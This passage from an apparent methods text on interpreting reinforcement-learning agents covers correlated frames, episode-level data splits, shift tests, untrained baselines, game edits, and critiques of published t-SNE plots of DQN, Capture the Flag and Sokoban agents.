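The first claim, that the pattern exists in the full space, holds for the class means. The energy doesn't depend on PCA, and Arditi, Ransome, and Lepori and colleagues all reproduced the geometry. Individual activations may not have their word's place on the grid, since they also depend on the preceding word.

The second claim also holds if the property it names is which words are neighbours in the walk. The geometry appears with new words, new arrangements and other graphs, and Matsutani and colleagues' probes recover neighbours from walks they weren't trained on. This evidence isn't enough to justify calling the property "the model's map of the grid".

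None of these experiments repeats the analysis on an untrained network, which would test the third claim. Training presumably produced the previous-token heads, without which the grid disappears. But the arrangement of these 16 words came from the list, and mixing can produce it even from random vectors.

The evidence supports only a weak form of the fourth claim. Changing or removing the plotted plane affects the model's prediction of the next word, so the model uses something in that plane. The original inference was that the model predicts well because it has organised the words into a grid. That remains unproven, and copying explains most of the accuracy. Lepori and colleagues tested models on questions that do require the grid and found that they made little use of it. The later demonstrations improved the answers without making the grid any clearer.

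## Sampling and testing the activations of a reinforcement-learning agent

In the word-grid experiments, the researchers chose what the model read. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) largely determines its own inputs, because each action affects what it sees next. Most of the checks so far treat the recorded inputs as independent samples, but frames from a game are far from independent.

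A state is the situation in the game at one moment, and an episode is one game from start to end. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. At a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full amount. Many agents have a network that estimates this value, or a separate value for each action, and researchers usually plot that network's activations.

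### What a recording of play contains

Consecutive states are nearly identical. In the standard Atari set-up, each input consists of the four latest frames, so successive inputs share three frames. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, recorded 120,000 states per game, with 512 activations each. They point out that standard clustering algorithms assume the samples are independent, but samples from an agent are not.

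They addressed this by assigning each state to a cluster partly based on the states just before and after it. This makes the clusters tidier, but it also makes long stays in one cluster more likely by construction, so such stays are weaker evidence that the agent's play has distinct phases. They also clustered the states by their t-SNE coordinates and value estimates instead of their activations, so the clusters would differ somewhat in value regardless.

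The agent's policy determines which states appear in the sample. An agent that never reaches the second level produces no activations for it, so a missing clump reflects how the agent plays rather than what its network can represent. The policy and the rules of the game also make some properties of states occur together. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and can eventually mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Because it always has a pickaxe just before it mines a diamond, activations recorded at those moments can't distinguish a representation of diamonds from one of pickaxes.

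Picking frames at random from the whole recording also gives long episodes too much weight. The median length of Naderi and colleagues' 10,000 episodes was 632 steps, but five episodes reached the 10,000-step limit. Each of those five would contribute about 16 times as many dots to the plot as an episode of median length.

### How much 120,000 frames are worth

In a first-order autoregressive model, each value is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus fresh noise, so frames $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. For a long recording of $n$ frames with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is approximately

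$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If successive frames have a correlation of 0.98, the last factor is $1.98/0.02=99$. An average over 120,000 frames is then only as precise as an average over about 1,200 independent frames ($120{,}000/99$). A standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of about ten.

Keeping every hundredth frame leaves 1,200 frames, and the correlation between neighbouring ones falls to $0.98^{100}\approx0.13$. By the same formula, they are equivalent to about 920 independent frames. Discarding 99 per cent of the recording therefore loses only about a quarter of its information about the average, and it makes t-SNE much faster.

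The figure of 1,200 applies to one quantity under one model. A ball's position may become unpredictable after a few seconds, while a level's layout may stay the same for a whole episode. If the 120,000 frames come from 120 episodes, they contain only 120 independent observations of the layout. Correlation between successive frames can also mislead when an activation combines fast noise with slow drift, because the noise lowers that correlation even though the drift persists for thousands of frames. Correlations at gaps of 10, 100 and 1,000 frames are therefore also worth checking.

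### Sampling, splitting and counting neighbours

A plot of 3,000 dots could use ten frames, at least 100 frames apart, from each of 300 episodes. Naderi and colleagues sampled more sparsely, taking only one or two states per episode for each test.

The episodes also have to differ. Many Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that always takes its highest-rated action from the same starting position can repeat the same episode 300 times. Baram and colleagues prevented this by having their agent take a random action 5 per cent of the time. Random starting positions also help. With either method, the researcher should check for duplicate episodes before dividing the data.

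When a probe is trained and tested, all frames from an episode should go in either the training set or the test set, because randomly splitting the frames of an unthinned recording would put near-copies of most test frames in the training data. Only the training episodes should be used to fit a projection to labels or to choose a layer or settings.

Nearest-neighbour counts need a similar precaution. A frame's ten nearest activations may come from the five frames before it and the five after. Nearly all of these share its label and stay beside it in the plot, so label agreement and neighbour recall both look excellent. Before finding the ten nearest, the researcher should exclude frames from the same episode within, say, 200 steps, or exclude the whole episode.

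t-SNE has the same difficulty before anyone counts anything. At a perplexity of 30, a point's effective neighbours in an unthinned recording may all come from about two seconds of play, if the agent acts 15 times a second. The plot then consists of short strings, each a single moment in a single game. Colouring the dots by episode makes this obvious. A clump that contains frames from only one episode is not yet evidence of a category.

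### Colouring by value, time and score first

In many games, score rises with time and value changes with both. Naderi and colleagues' agent predicted a lot of future reward at the start of an episode and almost none later, because Crafter rewards each achievement only once. The agent has no memory, but its inventory shows how far it has progressed. A cluster of states with many tools is therefore also a cluster of late states with low values, and a researcher who colours the plot only by tools won't notice this.

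The layer just before the output has a further problem. If its activation is $h$, the network's value estimate is a weighted sum

$$V=w\cdot h+b$$

so two states whose estimates differ by $\Delta V$ must be at least $|\Delta V|/\lVert w\rVert$ apart in the full space. If the weights $w$ have a length of 0.5, states whose values differ by 2 are at least 4 apart. There is always a direction along which the value estimate rises steadily, even in an untrained network, and a linear probe for that estimate can be perfect without showing anything about learning.

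States with similar outputs often lie close together, though they don't have to. Training acts on this layer only through the outputs, so it does little to preserve differences that aren't needed to compute them. Two situations that look unrelated to a person may end up close together because moving left is the best action in both and the expected reward is about the same.

To test whether a pattern reflects more than the network's outputs, the researcher can remove the output directions from every activation and redraw the plot. In a network that outputs a separate value for each of 18 actions, this means removing up to 18 of 512 directions. If the clumps disappear, they mostly reflected the outputs. The researcher can also plot an earlier layer.

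A claim that the activations represent a specific property needs its own comparison. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, suppose a probe predicts from the activations whether there is a tunnel through the wall, with 90 per cent accuracy on new episodes. A second probe, given only the value estimate, the time since the start of the episode and the score, reaches 88 per cent. The first probe's accuracy is then very little evidence that the network represents tunnels. The second probe should be able to fit nonlinear relationships, since tunnels may be most common in the middle of a game.

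These comparisons should also include the action probabilities. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018), a study of brain recordings, simulated neurons whose activity depended only on the probability of choosing an action. The standard analysis classified 38 per cent of them as representing the value of a single action.

### Shifting labels in time

Shuffling labels frame by frame is too weak a comparison because it destroys their smoothness, as it does with the rows of a PCA plot. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein measured how often unrelated slow signals seem connected. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with value estimates from an unrelated simulated task. The standard test classified 42 per cent of these neurons as representing the value of exactly one action, when chance should have given about 10 per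 cent. It did the same for 36 per cent of real neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from a rat's auditory cortex, all recorded in experiments unrelated to the task. Doubling the length of the simulated sessions didn't help.

Shifting the labels in time keeps them smooth and breaks only their alignment with the activations. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives a version with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose an episode has 100 frames after thinning, and the label is whether an enemy is on screen. The researcher takes the activations from the middle 62 frames and measures how well they match the labels at the same times. They then repeat this with the labels moved by 1 to 19 frames in either direction. If $m$ of the 39 alignments, counting the true one, match at least as well as the true one, and $N$ is the largest shift, the cautious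 p-value is

$$p=\frac{m}{N+1}$$

With $N=19$, the true alignment must give a better match than every other alignment for the p-value to reach 0.05. Harris shows that the simpler formula, $m/39$, can produce up to twice as many false positives as it should, because neighbouring shifts give similar results. In simulations, the cautious test gave a false positive in 10 of 1,000 cases where the two series were unrelated, and detected the connection in 869 of 1,000 cases where there was one. The researcher can combine episodes by applying the same shift to each and adding up the matches.

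The guarantee requires one of the two series to be stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The presence of enemies may be stationary, but score and elapsed time are not, because they rise throughout the episode. Some versions of the test wrap the end of the series round to the beginning to use every frame, which puts a score's highest values right before zero. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) points out that a test with such circular shifts is valid only if the shifts would not change the statistics of unrelated series.

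If a label rises or falls over the episode, it is better to use labels from other episodes at the same time step. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, likewise recommend deliberately mismatched pairs for recordings of people listening to speech. They found that shuffling, circular shifts and phase randomisation rest on different assumptions and can give biased results.

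Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed recordings from rats using labels from other sessions, and the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), applying the same test to their own earlier recordings. The share fell too, but it stayed above chance in several brain areas. They also argue that the test can be too strict. Their sessions all had a similar structure, so value estimates from one session were correlated with those from another, and a real value neuron could fail the test.

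Games have the same structure, since every episode starts with a score of zero. An activation that follows the score in its own episode will also match the scores from other episodes fairly well. If it doesn't match its own episode's score better than the others, it may still represent the score, but we can't tell from the recording whether it represents elapsed time instead.

### Pixels, memory and an untrained agent

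The baselines for other networks apply here too, but an untrained agent plays badly and so sees different states. Comparing its games with the trained agent's games therefore mixes the effect of training on the network with its effect on play. To separate them, the trained agent should play, and the untrained network should then process the same recorded frames. This is easy for the agents that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) trained themselves for *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because they also released a copy from before training.

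The researcher should also run the same projection on the pixels and, if possible, on the emulator's memory. An Atari game keeps its whole state in 1,024 bits. If those bits form the same clumps as the activations, the game itself has distinct phases. Pixels also matter because many games display the score, and a network can detect the digits.

### Comparing one agent with another

Such and colleagues point out that a plot of one agent's activations doesn't apply to another agent, or even to a second training run of the same algorithm. Each run learns its own representation. Reordering an agent's 512 units, and the weights to match, would leave its play unchanged but move every activation to a different position in the full space. Activations from two agents plotted together could therefore form two clumps even if the agents had learned the same thing.

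They used the game's memory instead, because its bits mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. They combined the memory states from all the agents, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA, and then ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 30. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained with two of the algorithms (A2C and ES) visited similar states, while agents trained with a third (Ape-X) spent their time in a separate region with higher scores.

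A plot of the states that agents visit shows where they go, but not their activations. Two agents could visit the same states and represent them differently. To compare representations, the researcher collects equal numbers of states from each agent, runs every network on the combined set, and compares relationships within each network. For example, they can count how many of a state's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. Comparing two runs of the same algorithm shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. The researcher should also report the results separately for each agent's own states, since a network may behave oddly in states that its own play never reaches.

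Such and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from a frame which algorithm had produced it. Across 13 games, average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They tested on 20 per cent of the frames. If they drew these at random, nearly identical frames appeared in both the training and test sets, and the scores overstate how recognisable the algorithms are.

### Editing the game

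In a simulator, a researcher can change one thing in the game, such as the position of an enemy, leave everything else alone, and run the network on the new state. This kind of test is rarely possible with photographs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier tools of this kind as showing users how an agent would have acted if, for example, the player had been somewhere else.

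In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used such edits to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. They had collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps, and only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. They changed only the displayed number, by holding it fixed, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early, so the digits did affect its play. But the highlighting hardly changed, so it couldn't show which edits would harm the agent's play.

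Suppose an agent's activations form one group when it can mine a diamond and another when it can't, and the group averages are 6 units apart. If the groups reflect this difference, removing the agent's pickaxe should move an activation most of the way from the first average to the second. If the activation moves 5 units in that direction, and removing an irrelevant item moves it only 0.3, the prediction holds for that state. The researcher fixes the direction beforehand, using other episodes, and repeats the test on a few hundred states. The same test works along PCA axes, but standard t-SNE can't add the edited states to an existing plot.

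Naderi and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of this type, although they measured the value estimate rather than the activations. Before each test, they wrote down which versions of a state should get higher values. The last column gives the success rate expected if the values were in random order.

| Edit | Prediction | States tested | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the inventories of an early and a late state | Both states have a lower value with the late inventory | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
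| Remove the diamonds, the iron pickaxe or both | Highest value with both present | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | Highest value with both present | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Replace a ripe plant with an unripe one | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

The inventory result is the most convincing. In the other three tests, the original state should always get the higher value, so a network that gave lower values to anything unusual would pass them too. Such a network would fail the inventory test, where the swap should raise the value of the late state and lower that of the early one.

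A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Mining ordinary stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the agent's value estimate was typically lower with the pickaxe than without it. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the extra tool in the inventory, which signals that fewer rewards are left. The network may therefore represent the rule about stone even though its value estimate is lower with the pickaxe. The activations could show whether it does, because they can vary along several dimensions at once.

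Edits can easily change more than intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the player, which also changes the player's distance from every enemy. They prefer changing the game's state to painting over pixels, because the game then renders a consistent image. If the network's input is four frames, the edit has to appear in all four, or an object will seem to vanish mid-game. Agents with memory are harder to test because they may still carry information from before the edit.

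Some simulators don't allow edits. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead trained a second network to generate new game screens and searched for ones that made the agent favour a particular action. For every action in Seaquest, they found screens where the agent favoured that action with very little oxygen left, although the only sensible choice was to go up for air. They then watched the agent play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. This confirmation in the real game is essential because the generated screens may contain errors.

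Besides editing the game to see what changes an activation, the researcher can edit the activation itself to see what it affects afterwards, as with other networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The experimenters added a pattern meaning "never" to the parts of the agent's memory that correspond to certain squares. They then used a probe to read the agent's plan from its memory four steps later, with and without the change.

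## What published plots of game-playing agents support

The best-known plots of game-playing agents show activations from the last hidden layer of the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2015. Networks of this design learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and overall they played about as well as a professional games tester. A DQN estimates the total future reward for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The last hidden layer's 512 activations feed directly into these estimates.

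### Two plots of Space Invaders

The DQN researchers ran t-SNE on the network's last-layer activations from two hours of the agent playing Space Invaders. Screens that looked alike tended to lie close together in the plot, as one would expect from the pixels. Some screens that looked different also lay close together when the network predicted similar rewards for them. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned a representation suited to playing well.

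Training is likely to give screens with similar estimates similar activations at this layer, because it changes the activations only through the estimates. The published examples are also a selection. Two hours of play at 15 decisions a second gives 108,000 states and about 5.8 billion pairs, so almost any layout would put some unlike screens side by side. A comparison across many pairs would be more convincing. Among pairs of screens that differ equally in their pixels, those with similar estimates should have more similar activations, and this effect should be weaker in an untrained network.

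For a second plot, the researchers added 30 minutes of human play and ran the same network on it. The human and agent dots overlapped, so the researchers concluded that the representation generalises to states produced by other players and that the agent goes through sequences of states similar to a human's.

Overlap between the human's and the agent's dots is poor evidence both that the representation generalises and that the agent played like a human. If the two reached nearly identical screens, their dots would overlap in any network, and the representation had nothing new to generalise to. If they reached different screens and the network gave those screens similar activations, the overlap doesn't show that the agent played like a human.

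Comparing the pixels would show which of these happened. The overlap is easy to measure in the full activation space by counting how many of each state's nearest neighbours from other games come from human play. Human play made up a fifth of the recording, so perfect mixing would put that share at about 20 per cent. The researchers could test generalisation by having the agent take over from positions that humans had reached and comparing the reward it then collected with the network's estimate.

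Two other graphs from the same work are better evidence that the network learned something about the games. In Breakout, the estimated value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall and to more than 23 after it did. In Pong, the estimate for moving the paddle down fell to −0.9 when moving down would have lost a point, while the estimate for moving up stayed high. These are single examples, and they concern the network's output rather than the arrangement of its activations.

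### Skills in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, tried to infer whole strategies from this kind of plot. The article combines results from three shorter papers, including the one by Baram and colleagues. They trained DQNs on three Atari games, recorded 120,000 states for each, reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with PCA and ran t-SNE on the result. They then coloured the dots by facts about the game, such as the position of the ball, and looked at the screens in each cluster.

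In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until it had finished the tunnel. It then moved to clusters that differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Every path from the digging clusters to these later ones went through a single spot on the map. Zahavy and colleagues interpret the digging as an "option", meaning a skill with a definite start and end.

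In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. The plot separated states by whether oxygen was low or high and by whether a diver was on board. In Pacman, the plot grouped states by the number of pellets left in the maze, and the agent collected the four bonus pellets in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left.

Zahavy and colleagues conclude from these plots that DQNs learn to group states into a hierarchy, and that this grouping explains the networks' success. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own results. The Seaquest plot also shows clusters and a skill, but that agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts scored about 100,000.

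### Bricks, oxygen bars and black frames

A DQN's activations depend only on the last four frames, so every cluster must correspond to some visible difference between screens. Comparing the activations with the pixels and with those of an untrained network would show whether the network enlarged that difference or just passed it on, but Zahavy and colleagues report neither comparison.

In Breakout, a broken brick doesn't come back until the agent has cleared the whole wall, so a tunnel through the bricks stays open until then. Any plot that separates screens with a tunnel from screens without one, even a plot of raw pixels, will therefore show a group of states that the agent leaves only once per wall.

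One small Breakout cluster contains states in which a bug let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, and Zahavy and colleagues infer that the network represents the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. The high values suggest that the network had learned what follows when the ball gets above the wall. The separate cluster adds little evidence for this, because a ball above an unbroken wall also looks unusual on screen.

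Pellets in Pacman also disappear permanently, and the agent collected the bonus pellets at very specific times. As a result, the number of pellets left, the agent's position and the time since the start all change together, and the plot can't show which of them the network represents.

The case for learning is stronger in Seaquest. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver on board, which determines whether surfacing refills the oxygen or loses a life. The oxygen bar is small too. Suppose a full bar and an empty one differ in 60 of a frame's 7,056 pixels, while the moving submarines and sharks typically change 300. Oxygen then accounts for only a sixth of the changed pixels, so a pixel plot probably wouldn't sort the screens by oxygen level. If the trained network's activations do and an untrained network's don't, training must have made the activations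 more sensitive to the bar.

Other Seaquest clusters have simpler causes. In two of the low-oxygen clusters, the oxygen bar flickers. In three more clusters, the submarine has just been destroyed and appears in black and white, as drops, or not at all.

The first frames of each game also formed clusters of their own. The network takes four frames as input, so at the start of a game the program fills the missing ones with zeros. The first input is three quarters zeros, the second half and the third a quarter, so they look unlike any later input. Zahavy and colleagues noticed that the network gave these states wrong values, and they suggest repeating the first frame instead of using zeros. This is a good use of a plot because it drew attention to a fault that someone can confirm and fix without relying on the plot.

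### Ten thousand random clusterings

Zahavy and colleagues also built a model of the agent's skills automatically. They clustered the states by t-SNE coordinates and value estimates, as in the paper by Baram and colleagues, and considered the states just before and after each one. They had tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but preferred the plot coordinates because these were fast and gave "nice results". Gaps that t-SNE created could therefore become boundaries between skills.

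They tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows reaching one to seven states in each direction, which makes 77 combinations. They chose among the candidates by four criteria:

- how compact the clusters are
- how rarely the agent switches between them
- how predictable the next cluster is
- how well the model's values match the network's

They then scored 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none did better than the chosen one. The formula for permutation tests gives a p-value of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

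This result rules out very little. If each state gets one of 20 cluster labels at random, the agent stays in a cluster for an average of $20/19$, or about 1.05, states. When it leaves, it is equally likely to move to any of the other 19 clusters, so the entropy of the next cluster is $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2 bits.

Suppose someone cuts the t-SNE map into 20 arbitrary pieces. Successive states are nearly identical, so they usually fall in the same piece. If the agent stays in one piece for three seconds, 45 successive states share a label. If it then moves to one of two neighbouring pieces with equal probability, the entropy is only 1 bit. Arbitrary pieces would therefore have much lower entropy than random labels, even on a map of an untrained network.

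For a fairer comparison, the researcher could pick 20 states at random and assign every other state to the nearest of them on the map. These clusters would be about as continuous in time as the published ones, but their boundaries would be set without regard to any gaps between points on the map. If the published model still performed better, that would be evidence that the positions of its boundaries matter. Because the published model was the best of at least 77, each model compared with it should also be the best of 77, each built from a different random set of 20 states.

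The model has few transitions between clusters partly because Zahavy and colleagues removed every transition with a probability below 0.1, which leaves at most ten ways out of any cluster. They then took the small number of transitions in Pacman as a sign that the agent spends long periods in well-defined regions.

The same circularity is clearer in *Visualizing Dynamics*, by Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016). They reason that a deterministic agent in a deterministic game should produce predictable transitions, so they chose the clustering with the lowest entropy. They then report that each cluster leads to only a few others, which is what low entropy means. They describe the paper as work in progress that still lacks most of the quantitative results for their criteria.

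### Value estimates, held-out games and the score

Some of the evidence in these papers doesn't depend on how the plot looks. One test asks whether the model's rewards and transitions agree with the network's value estimates. If $r$ lists the average reward that the agent collects on the way from each cluster to the next, $P$ contains the transition probabilities, and $\gamma^k$ is the discount for a stay of $k$ steps, the values of the clusters are

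$$V=(I-\gamma^kP)^{-1}r$$

For a single cluster that always leads back to itself, with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, this gives $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. (Both papers print a plus sign instead of the minus, which is presumably a misprint and would give 0.53.) Zahavy and colleagues found that these values were very similar to the network's average estimates for the clusters.

This is good evidence that the network's estimates fit the rewards in the game, but weak evidence for the clusters. If the estimates are accurate, two clusters of randomly assigned states could also pass the test, because each would have about the average estimate and lead to about the average reward.

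In another experiment, Zahavy and colleagues built a model from 100 games and estimated separate transition probabilities for the high-scoring and low-scoring ones. They then followed 60 held-out games and dropped any game as soon as its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring games. The remaining games had a higher average reward than the full set, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman.

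The clusters contain some information about how well a new game will go. However, the new games may not have been kept completely separate, because as the experiment is described, the features of every state were computed before the games were divided, and those features normally include the t-SNE coordinates. The experiment should also compare the clusters with a simpler predictor, such as the number of bricks left after a given time, which might predict a bad game just as well.

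The paper's most testable idea came from saliency maps, which showed that the value estimates were sensitive to the score digits on the screen. In Breakout, the second wall looks just like the first except for the score. The best agents of the time got about 450 of a possible 896 points, and one wall is worth 448. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the network fails on the second wall because it relies too much on the score digits, and they propose training an agent that can't see the digits. Atrey and colleagues later edited the score in a different game, Amidar, and showed that such digits can affect an agent's play.

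### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) supports its t-SNE plot with several other measurements. The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and the map changes from game to game. Unlike DQNs, these agents have memory, so their activations can contain information that is no longer on the screen.

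In the plot, the dots clustered by flag status, by the kind of room the agent was in and by whether it was waiting to re-enter the game. Much of this clustering could reflect what was on the screen. On indoor maps, the red team's base is red, the blue team's is blue, empty rooms are grey and corridors are yellow, and the display shows the status of the flags.

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained linear probes on the agent's full internal state. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. The 200 probes used 4.5 million moments of play, the number one player experiences in 1,000 complete games. Each split between training and test data kept all the moments from a game together.

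The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUROC of 0.91 for the trained agent and 0.70 for a weaker agent that had learned by playing against itself. The comparison also included an untrained agent and copies from different stages of training. The trained agent first acquired information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about its teammate's situation.

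These probes address the first three claims much better than a plot can. But without a probe trained on the screen itself, we can't tell how much of the information was simply visible there. And if the probes for each agent used that agent's own games, the comparison mixes differences between the networks with differences in how the agents played.

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons whose activation indicated the answer to one of the questions. They searched 100 games for the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no", and called the neuron distinctly selective if this gave the correct answer more than 97 per cent of the time. The main agent had four such neurons for the basic game situations and the self-play agent had two. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games of training, this information was spread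 across many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it.

The 97 per cent threshold is hard to judge without knowing how often the answer is "yes". If a teammate holds the flag 2 per cent of the time, always answering "no" is right 98 per cent of the time. If the answer is "yes" half the time, 97 per cent is impressive. Averaging the accuracy on "yes" moments with the accuracy on "no" moments would remove the ambiguity, because always answering "no" would then score 50 per cent in both cases.

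Jaderberg and colleagues also identified skills from what the agents did, which is sounder than clustering a t-SNE plot because the skills don't depend on the plot. They described each two seconds of play by facts from the game engine, such as the distance to each flag, compressed these descriptions with a separate network and sorted them into 32 clusters. One cluster contained moments when an agent waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. They could measure how often humans and other agents did the same, and mark where those moments fell on the t-SNE plot.

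None of this tests the fourth claim. Saliency maps showed which parts of the screen affected the value estimate, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no experiment that changes the agent's internal state, such as silencing the teammate neuron during play.

### Plans in Sokoban

In recent studies of agents that play Sokoban, the main evidence comes from probes and interventions rather than from projections. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents learned by trial and error without being given a model of the game, so whether they plan at all is an open question. The studies examine a type of recurrent network called DRC. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

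*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compared probes on the network's memory with probes on the observation (the puzzle as the network receives it). The layout alone partly predicts the plan, because a box next to a target will probably move onto it. The comparison, which the DQN plots lack, shows how much better simple probes predict the plan from the memory than from the layout.

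The paper then used the probes' directions to change the agent's route in levels that offer a shortcut to either the agent or a box. Changing the agent's path worked very well. Changing a box's path worked less often, but still much more often than the same intervention with random vectors, though these are a lenient control, as they were for the word grid. The paper repeated the work on one-layer and nine-layer versions of the network, so the conclusion doesn't rest on a single design.

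*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes for several properties and tested which of those properties the agent's behaviour depends on. The probe with the strongest effect predicts, for every square, the direction in which a box there will move. Changing the activations to alter this probe's output also changed where the boxes went.

The paper reports strong evidence that the network represents a plan and uses it, but very limited evidence that the network searches, meaning that it compares alternative plans. A plot would easily blur this distinction. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and right, and later showed another route. But the paper reports no sign that the network represented two plans at the same time or had a mechanism for choosing between them.

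*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines how the network builds its plan. It analyses how the activations develop over time and the network's convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that a layer applies at every square. Analysing the weights can rule out explanations that probes leave open, because the weights determine which calculations the network can perform.

| Study | Evidence apart from the plot | Comparison | Intervention on activations |
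|---|---|---|---|
| DQN in Space Invaders | Value estimates over time in two other games | Human play | None |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Value consistency, held-out games, saliency maps | Random clusters | None |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Probes for 200 features, single neurons | Untrained and weaker agents | None |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* | Probes for planned moves | Probes on the observation | Yes, with random vectors as a control |

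### Re-analysing the DQN plots

The older claims are about DQNs in general, so researchers can test them on new agents without the original recordings. They could train five DQNs on Breakout and Seaquest, record a few hundred games from each, and keep a subset of the frames. They could then run the trained networks and several untrained ones on those frames. If the trained networks' activations separate by tunnels, oxygen and divers more clearly than both the untrained networks' activations and the pixels do, training contributed to the clusters.

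Whether the network uses the clusters in its last layer needs no experiment, only the weights. If $w_a$ contains the weights for action $a$ and $\Delta$ is the difference between the averages of two clusters, moving an activation from one cluster to the other changes the estimate by

$$w_a\cdot\Delta$$

Breakout has four actions, so the estimates depend on at most four of the 512 dimensions. Suppose two cluster averages are 6 apart, and their difference has a length of 2 within those four dimensions. The rest of the difference has a length of $\sqrt{36-4}\approx5.7$. It makes up 89 per cent of the squared distance but doesn't affect any estimate.

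A pattern in the last layer therefore either reflects the estimates themselves or goes unused, so a plot of that layer is a poor place to look for a skill that guides the agent. An earlier layer would be better because the network performs further calculations on its activations.

Editing the game can test the skills directly. In Seaquest, a researcher could take a state in which the submarine is about to surface with one diver and remove the diver. If the network represents why the diver matters, the activation should move towards the cluster of states without divers, and the agent should stay underwater. As a control, the researcher could change the number of lives shown on the display, altering a similar number of pixels.

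In Breakout, the researcher could mirror the wall so that the half-finished tunnel is on the right. If the agent has learned to dig tunnels, it should keep digging there, and the activations should stay in or near the digging clusters. If it has only learned a routine for the left side, it will probably start a new tunnel on the left.
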